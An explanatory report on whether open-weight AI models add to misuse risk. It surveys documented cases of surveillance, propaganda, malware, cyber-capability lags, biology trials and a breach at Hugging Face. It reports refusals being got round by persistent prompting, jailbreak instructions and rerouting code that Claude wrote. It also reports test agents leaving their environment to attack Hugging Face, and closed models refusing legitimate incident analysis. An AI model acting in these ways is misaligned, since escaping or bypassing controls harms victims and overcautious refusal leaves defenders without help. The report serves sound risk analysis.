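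Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to get round this. The part that writes dossiers once had a warrant check, but it is now off by default, and the platform keeps the data indefinitely. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Mali's security services detain and abduct opposition figures, journalists and campaigners. Anthropic doesn't connect Lakana 360 to any particular arrest, but a system like this could make such people much easier to find.

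Claude helped design and write the software, but other language models, which run on the platform's own computers in Mali, produce the dossiers. When Anthropic banned the consultant's account, the consultant lost Claude's help with further development, but the platform kept running. Anthropic acknowledges that its bans "do not affect the deployed product".

The company's best chance to stop Lakana 360 was while the consultant was still building it, because no AI developer had any control over the platform once it was running. An earlier ban might have delayed the platform or left it unfinished, although a government could have hired programmers or paid for another AI service instead.

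Without capable open models, the service would have had trouble automating its dossiers in the same way. It would have had to send Malians' phone records to a hosted model, probably one run by a foreign company, which might have noticed and cut it off. It might also have refused to share such sensitive data. But much of the platform doesn't need a language model. States were intercepting calls and storing phone records long before such models existed, and human analysts can write dossiers, only more slowly. The local models probably made the surveillance cheaper and harder to interrupt, but some version of it would have been possible without them.

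Supporters of open models can point out that the consultant built much of the system with a closed model, Claude, even though Anthropic's rules prohibit such surveillance. Critics can reply that Anthropic was at least able to cut off the consultant's access, whereas nobody outside Mali can take away the local models.

Safeguards often miss surveillance work because much of a surveillance system is ordinary software, such as databases, maps and search pages. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iranian security agencies. Claude had refused their explicit requests for profiles and propaganda but had helped with many of their programming tasks. One result was a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that secretly collected social media users' identities.

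Further prompting can also overcome a model's refusal. A Chinese user asked Claude to turn source material into a weekly report on suppressing unrest. Claude declined at first, but after more prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to control. Anthropic says it is using such failures to improve its safeguards.

### Propaganda from a self-hosted Llama

CopyCop is a Russian influence network that runs fake news websites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 sites that the network created in 2025, many posing as local media in the United States, France, Germany and Canada. The company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American who lives in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

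The network uses a language model to rewrite articles from real news outlets, often with a pro-Russian slant. Recorded Future concludes that it very likely runs a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3, with its safeguards removed, on its own servers. Dougan had talked about using an "uncensored" Llama model, and a French television interview with him showed a script that called a program for running models locally. Some articles contained stray model output with a knowledge cutoff date close to Llama's. The Washington Post and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU helped pay for the servers.

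Dougan said he wanted other models because Western ones were biased against Russia. He asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles that he could use to fine-tune an open-weight model on the government's point of view. Because the weights were open, Meta could not prevent this by refusing him access or closing an account.

The choice seems to have made the network's articles somewhat worse. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and Recorded Future found published articles in which the model asked for clarification or explained that it couldn't visit websites. The models the network probably used have only about 8 billion weights, roughly a hundredth as many as Muse Spark Open. A network that switched to one of the best current open models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

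People can fill fake news sites just as easily with a closed model. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 invented news outlets. Anthropic traced the sites to a single account and removed the account before the sites built a real audience. CopyCop's stories, by contrast, regularly attract many real readers.

The difference in audience may have little to do with the models. CopyCop depends on sympathetic influencers to spread its stories, while LKM's network consisted mostly of new fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Russian operation, in which somebody generated seven posts with one ChatGPT request. OpenAI later found six of them on X. The most popular, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while the least popular,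 from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The same model wrote both posts, so the number of followers probably mattered much more than the model.

### LameHug and WormGPT

In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found malware called LameHug in emails to government officials. The attachment was disguised as a ministry document. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* explains that the malware collects information about the infected computer, looks for documents and sends them to the attackers. CERT-UA links it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Russia's special services control.

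The LameHug malware uses a language model to write commands during an attack. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, describes it as the first known malware to work this way and gives PromptSteal as another name for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, IBM analysts thought the method might make malware harder to detect because attackers could change its behaviour without sending a new program.

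The model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, whose weights are public. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the malware sent its requests to a copy hosted by Hugging Face. Alibaba had no control over that copy, but Hugging Face could have blocked the requests if it had recognised them. The attackers could have avoided that risk by running Qwen on their own server, but they would have had to maintain it.

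Several sellers have used the name WormGPT for criminal chatbots. The first WormGPT, which closed in 2023, was the service built on GPT-J that Hughes and colleagues discuss. In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported on two newer versions. One passed customers' requests to Grok, xAI's closed model, with instructions meant to defeat its safeguards. The other appeared to use Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. xAI could shut down the first by closing the seller's account, but Mistral couldn't stop a seller who ran Mixtral on private machines.

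### Actors who combine several models

Many of the people OpenAI catches misusing its models also use other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-speaking users who had ChatGPT write deceptive emails and improve hacking tools. They also researched how to automate more of this work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went ahead or, if so, with which model. Stop News, a Russian propaganda operation, asked ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for another company's video generator.

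In cases like these, each company sees only part of the operation. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* quotes OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo as saying that his team gets "just a glimpse" of how such actors use a particular model.

A later case shows that a refusal may achieve little. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching hashtags and cartoons online that its models did not seem to have produced.

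The user's reports also described a much larger effort to harass critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province alone. According to the reports, that province's teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and it doesn't say which model, if any, replaced ChatGPT in the Takaichi campaign. That campaign had little effect. The YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and most of the posts on X had no visible response.

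Other Chinese operators still chose ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to criticise American technology policy. One posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, while the other attacked US tariffs. OpenAI builds data centres, so it has an interest in how people view opposition to them, but it says the campaigns won almost no genuine engagement.

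Both groups could have freely downloaded capable Chinese models, but they used ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China. To do so, they had to disguise their location and risk a ban. OpenAI doesn't know why they preferred ChatGPT. They may have found it more convenient or better at writing natural English.

Sometimes even the user doesn't know which model is answering. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly sent some requests from their hosted services' customers to Claude and presented its answers as their own. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, was tracking a person and believed that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing the camera footage. An engineer building a system for a Chinese police force likewise believed that DeepSeek's model was answering. Anthropic competes with both companies, but if it is right, an investigator who interviewed these users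 would wrongly attribute both cases of surveillance to open developers' models.

### What actors do after a ban or a refusal

There is little direct evidence that actors move to open models after a ban. Most of those who reappeared in these records had returned to a closed service. Stop News went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024. OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that another propaganda operation it had stopped that year also used Claude. A maker of fake news in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to get around limits and avoid detection. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a banned platform was using Claude again within days.

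Refusals give people a clearer reason to switch models. Dougan turned to a version of Llama with its safeguards removed because other models would not write what he wanted, and the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. But people can also respond to a refusal by switching to another closed model. Employees of Z.ai tried to train their own model on Fable's answers to hacking problems, and gave up when Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, they then switched to its older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards weaker.

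These records would probably miss many actors who switch to open models. OpenAI and Anthropic can recognise people who return or who turn up at each other's services, but they can't track anyone who starts running a private copy of an open model. Some actors also have little need to switch after a ban because, like the consultant in Mali, they have already used a closed model to build something that works without it.

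| Type of model | Actor | Model | Result | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Russian espionage group | Claude | Theft of government and drone industry data | Disrupt the operation, but not recover the data |
| Closed | ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude, partly through stolen keys | Theft of customer data, and extortion | Ban accounts and alert victims |
| Closed | French-speaking hacktivist | Claude, through stolen keys | Break-ins at 14 or more organisations | Trace the campaign, but not identify the user from the customer's account |
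| Closed | Weapons group in Yemen | Claude | A rocket test that apparently failed | Block many requests and ban accounts, but not disable the offline tools |
| Closed | Two Chinese influence campaigns | ChatGPT | Almost no genuine engagement | Ban accounts |
| Closed and local | Consultant for Malian intelligence | Claude for building, unnamed local models for dossiers | Surveillance covering about 25 million SIM cards | End Claude's help, but not stop the platform |
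| Closed and local | Chinese defence researcher | Claude and an unnamed local model | Software for planning attacks on air defences | Ban accounts, but not reach the local model |
| Closed, possibly with open | User linked to Chinese police | ChatGPT; reportedly DeepSeek and Qwen | Harassment of critics; a campaign against Takaichi with little reach | Refuse to plan the campaign and ban the user |
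| Open, through a host | APT28 (moderate confidence) | Qwen | Malware for stealing documents from Ukrainian officials | Nothing for Alibaba; Hugging Face could block requests |
| Open, self-hosted | CopyCop | Stripped Llama 3 (very likely) | More than 300 fake websites in 2025 | Nothing |
| Open or closed | Sellers of WormGPT | GPT-J, Mixtral or Grok | Chatbots marketed to criminals | Close the seller's account, for Grok only |

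## How much an open release adds to the risk

Even if Meta had never published Llama, CopyCop's operators would probably have run fake news sites using a closed model or paid writers, so only part of the harm they do counts towards the marginal risk of releasing Llama. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for assessing marginal risk.

### The six steps

The method is adapted from computer security, where engineers plan defences by working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then establishes how much of this misuse happens without open models, and what already protects people from it, such as spam filters or criminal law.

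The analyst doesn't look for evidence that open models add to the risk until the fourth step. A model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus adds nothing to it. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples:

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Fake sexual images of real people |
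|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is easy to get |
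| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful use | Models fine-tuned to depict one person, easy for non-experts to use, with real victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same tools and have better access to their own systems | Nobody can recall the generators, but platforms can act against models of specific people |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

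They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images. The thousands of celebrity models on Civitai support their judgement about images. Their judgement about software flaws is less convincing now, because open models have improved so much since 2024. In tests, GLM-5.3 has built complete attacks on a Chrome flaw. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this doesn't prove that the model was open.

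Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. Four, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of marginal risk. The biological weapons study, for example, found that open language models could give accurate information about pandemic viruses, but people can also find such information on the internet. An incomplete study may still have reached the right conclusion, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk. The lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is small either.

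### What to compare a release with

Governments and companies soon took up the idea. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency that advises the US president, assessed open-weight models by their marginal risks and benefits. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting them at that point and recommended that the government monitor the risks. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025. Its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as they could make them, then compared them with existing open models. They found that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology.

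The main objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If OpenAI compares its model with the best open models already available, and the next developer compares its own with OpenAI's, each can truthfully report a small increase while nobody counts the total. As a hypothetical example, if each release led to 5% more successful attacks than the one before, the number of successful attacks would more than double after 15 releases.

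The method doesn't require such a comparison, since Kapoor and colleagues let analysts choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones. The right choice depends on who is deciding. A developer that wants to know what its own release will change has to use the current world as its baseline, because it can't undo earlier releases. A government setting a rule for all developers should compare a world in which they all publish with one in which none do. A release can look nearly harmless on the first comparison even if it belongs to a series that looks dangerous on the second.

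Kapoor and colleagues don't present the method as a complete guide to release decisions. An analyst can use it to examine known dangers but not unforeseen ones. It also doesn't show how to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or what society loses if a developer keeps a useful model closed.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Twenty of them would succeed without the release of a new open model, and 30 would succeed if it were released and defences stayed the same. The model's uplift to attackers would then produce ten more successful attacks.

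But defenders can use the model too. If they use it to stop a quarter of the 30 attacks, 22.5 remain on average, more than the original 20, so the release did harm. If they stop 40%, 18 remain and the release helped. The two effects cancel out when defenders stop a third.

This simple version leaves out what defenders would have done without the release. If they could have used closed models to stop 30% of attacks anyway, only 14 of the original 20 would have succeeded without the release, so 18 successful attacks with it is a worse outcome. For defenders as well as attackers, the calculation has to count only what the release adds.

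An open release can also increase the number of attackers. If another 500 people try because the tool is easy to use and private, and they succeed at the same rate as the others, there would be 45 successful attacks before defenders respond. Defenders would then have to stop more than 55% of them to bring the total back to 20. Attacks also differ in severity, so a release could reduce the number of break-ins and still do harm if it made one catastrophic attack possible.

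Nobody has reliable figures for all these quantities. Researchers have mostly measured the models' abilities, which is much easier than counting attackers or the attacks that defenders prevent.

### How far open models trail closed ones

One useful measure is how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

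AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as attacking a website or working out how a program works without seeing its source code. The tasks ranged from ones suited to somebody with a technical job and little security experience to ones that require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

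The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a little less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for cyber work even at its release. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore probably longer than seven months.

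The open models were much cheaper to run than Claude, both in the network attack and on separate tasks. On the separate tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker could run DeepSeek more than 40 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5, so a cheap model that often fails may still be useful to a criminal willing to keep trying.

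The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. A model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. AISI also warns that its results apply only to cyber abilities.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached almost the same result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its general abilities to those of a model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the strongest closed models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

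CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for these tests because it wanted to know what the models could do. The public gets less help from a closed model than its score suggests, so the practical gap between open and closed models may be smaller than the gap in scores. An open model that is four months behind could easily be more useful to somebody whose requests a closed service would block.

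GLM-5.2 has some built-in safeguards. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which had no stated criminal purpose. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who runs it privately can remove the refusals.

Later in July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 was slightly lower, so small differences in these scores mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on about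 half of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, the best American models reached step 28 or 29 on average. Kimi K3 averaged step 17, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if somebody gave it initial access and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

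### Newer open models

How GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, compares with the best closed models depends on the test. Z.ai's own results, reported by Axios, put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities, but behind both on ExploitBench. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores highest among open-weight models on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many cyber tests. Its score matches the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A single favourable test can therefore make an open model look as capable as the best closed ones when it is still about half a year behind overall.

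*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published the model's weights. In the newest result, the model still performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The networks had stronger security than The Last Ones, and one had antivirus software on every machine. No open-weight model had performed that well before. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the model refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42.

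| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Various | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, combined cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
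| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index (Barry) | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, three new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

These figures don't show a steady trend since early 2026, and AISI thinks the lag has stayed about the same. The lag in general ability is similar. Epoch AI puts it at an average of four months since January 2026, while its earlier estimate was three months.

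Even if the lag stays constant, the risk can grow, because open models keep getting better. The danger to a small business with modest defences depends on how capable the models that strangers can freely download are, however much better the newest closed models are. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two closed OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, although AISI hadn't planted a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. If the usual lag holds, an open model will be able to do the same as the two newer models by about the middle of 2027.

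### What a few months are worth

If open models are about five months behind the leading closed ones, a leading developer that keeps its model closed delays general access to similar abilities by about five months. The marginal risk of publishing that model is then roughly the extra harm people would do with it in those months, which may be far less than the total harm they could do with it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. A single developer can't extend it unless others hold back too, because it ends when any of them publishes an equally capable model.

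Developers of open models can use the same reasoning to excuse almost any release. Z.ai could argue that without GLM-5.3, people would have had to wait only a few months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could reply that criminals already had GLM-5.3. Both arguments might be correct, but the two companies could have kept these abilities out of general circulation for longer by agreeing to wait. This is the accumulation problem again, and developers can't solve it if each assesses only its own models.

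The lag may also depend on how much open developers learn from closed models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of secretly distilling Claude on a large scale. In its experiments, distilled models could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity even when few of their training answers concerned those subjects. If distillation explains much of the open developers' speed, preventing it would lengthen the lag without their agreement. But Anthropic found no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched it on AISI's three networks within months. Restricting one model doesn't stop rivals from reaching a similar level by other means, such as doing their own research or distilling models on general sale.

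### Biology and the novice trial

Cyber tests are a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which takes laboratory skill, materials and equipment as well as information. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that access to information might not be the main obstacle to such an attack. Testing a model's knowledge can't show whether it is, so some researchers have observed people doing laboratory work.

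*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other relied on the internet. The tasks resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core set, so AI made no significant difference.

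The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but even that could have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from a moderate reduction to more than double.

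The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It can't rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished that a real difference would have been hard to detect. A small rise in the success rate could matter if many people tried, or if a single success could start an epidemic.

It also compared AI with the internet, so it measured the uplift from AI in general, not what an open release adds to existing closed models. If open models trail closed ones by a few months in biology too, the result probably applies to the open models of late 2025 or early 2026, but not to the much stronger ones available now. Anthropic similarly says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance.

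CAISI has at least tested what current open models refuse to answer. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows that the safeguards are weaker but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

The novice trial provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already have the laboratory skills that beginners lack. Anthropic describes five cases in which such scientists used Claude for work that could lead to medicines or vaccines but could also support biological weapons. It withholds their names and countries and does not claim that any of them meant harm.

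In the first case, a reseller's platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe fever and pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The platform's operator responded to such refusals by rerouting sensitive requests to another company's more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, because the operator described the task as a fix for excessive refusals.

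In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks the benefit was limited and mostly clerical.

The safeguards did much less in the other three cases. Another reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system, which took about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the fourth case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new variants. The stated purpose was to develop painkillers and other drugs, but the same system could produce paralysing toxins. In the last case, a researcher redesigning toxins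 for a national programme told Claude to keep the descriptions of some substances vague in progress reports.

An open model as good as Claude's best would have added the most risk in the first two cases. The bird flu researcher could have used a strong model instead of two weak ones, and the chikungunya group would not have needed a covert platform. In the other three cases, Claude gave much of the help anyway, so the main difference would have been that Anthropic never learned about the work. Anthropic eventually banned accounts and informed the authorities in some of the five cases, though the chikungunya platform soon regained access.

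Like the Chinese influence campaigns that used ChatGPT, all five went to some trouble to get access to a closed model when they could have downloaded an open one. That preference probably limited how much the open models of early and mid-2026 added to the risk. As open models improve, fewer people will have a reason to do this.

The cases don't show how much AI helped anyone work towards a weapon. Anthropic says they are not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted, a policy that would also favour closed models such as its own.

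## Whether defenders or attackers gain more from open models

An open release does less harm on balance if defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers do. The best-documented case of an open model helping a defender comes from a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face's internal systems from 9 to 13 July, as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). They reached some internal datasets and several access credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents ran on its models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off. The models had left their test environment. OpenAI hadn't meant to attack anyone, so this was an accident and not misuse, but Hugging Face had to respond much as it would have to a criminal attack.

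Hugging Face's staff needed to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but Forlini reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused a large part of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log had to leave the company. With AI, they finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

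The case is good evidence that an open model can help defenders when closed ones refuse. It is weaker evidence about whether defenders or attackers gain more overall, because the attacker was so unusual. A criminal couldn't have obtained OpenAI's unreleased prototype but could have downloaded GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. GLM-5.2 also didn't detect the break-in, which Hugging Face had already noticed through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts.

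Although Hugging Face distributes open models, it writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to choose and check a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Willison (2026) goes further in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. He thinks the restrictions on the best closed models may be making people less safe, because defenders lose help that anyone can get from Chinese open models.

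Closed developers can also vet defenders in advance and give them models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic have such programmes, and in August they still controlled access to the strongest hacking abilities, according to Epoch AI's *openai accidentally hacked hugging face*. These models might well have analysed a vetted security team's logs without refusing. But a team has to join before an attack, and during one it would still be sending stolen passwords to another company. Volunteers and small firms may also find it hard to prove who they are.

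Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, calls this overstated. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and has the hardware to run a very large model. A dentist's office has neither, so it depends on security companies to turn open models into something it can use. Some are trying, including Cisco, which has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code.

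### The patch gap

Somebody who finds a flaw in a program still has to repair it and get the repair to users. The patch gap is the time between a repair becoming visible and users installing it. Firefox's developers work in public, so anyone can read a repair before the browser's next version comes out. An attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack people whose browsers don't have the repair yet.

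Experts used to take a long time to exploit a flaw after its repair was published. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis of 25 such flaws, 16 of which took a month or more to exploit. In their study at Anthropic, they gave several Claude models the repairs for 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview turned eight of the repairs into working attacks, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The median wait for the repaired browser was 19 days. Opus 4.8, which was on general sale, produced two working attacks with its safeguards switched off for the test.

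The researchers tested only Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, so a real attacker would probably have needed further steps. But Mythos Preview also did well on Windows, whose source code Microsoft keeps secret. From 21 patches to the core of the operating system, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

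By autumn, an open model could attack the whole Firefox browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had already spent more than $100,000 on preparations and earlier tests, so a beginner could not have repeated the work for $1,000. They spent about as much again on Chrome, but GLM-5.3 failed to attack it.

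Before open models could do this, an attacker needed either rare skills or special access to a closed model, so GLM-5.3's release clearly added to what attackers could do. But the same experiment also helped defenders. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on a second, previously unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which repaired it on 27 October. The researchers make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

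Software makers can narrow the gap by keeping a fix private until they are ready to ship it and by releasing new versions more often. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough, since GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

### Early access for some or a model for everyone

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing programme. Mozilla used the model to find 271 flaws in Firefox. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. So at least one defender quickly used early access to repair flaws as well as find them.

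Mozilla's Bobby Holley thinks making every software flaw cheap to find will favour defenders in the long run because it "erodes the attacker’s long-term advantage" (quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). An attacker could always spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders couldn't afford to find them all. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agrees with Holley, as long as defenders can repair the flaws and get the repairs to users quickly.

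Holley's argument also applies to open models, since a flaw that GLM-5.3 finds is as useful to Mozilla as one that Mythos finds. With an open model, a volunteer who maintains a small but important program can search it for flaws without a company's permission, but attackers can start on the same day. Under Glasswing, defenders started before attackers, but only those Anthropic chose.

Developers can give defenders early access and then publish the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, but gave defenders only two weeks. In the Anthropic study, Firefox's developers typically took 19 days to release a fix they had already written, so a flaw that a partner found on the first day could easily still have been unpatched when attackers got the model. The Glasswing partners had more than four months before Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights.

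Even a long head start doesn't remove the danger. GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox in September and October, after Mozilla had repaired hundreds of flaws. Faster searching also produces more public repairs, and attackers can study each one to target users who haven't installed it. Early access therefore helps most when defenders can also update quickly.

Some security officials already treat a head start over attackers as the most that defenders can get. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people.

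### Lambert's prediction and October 2026

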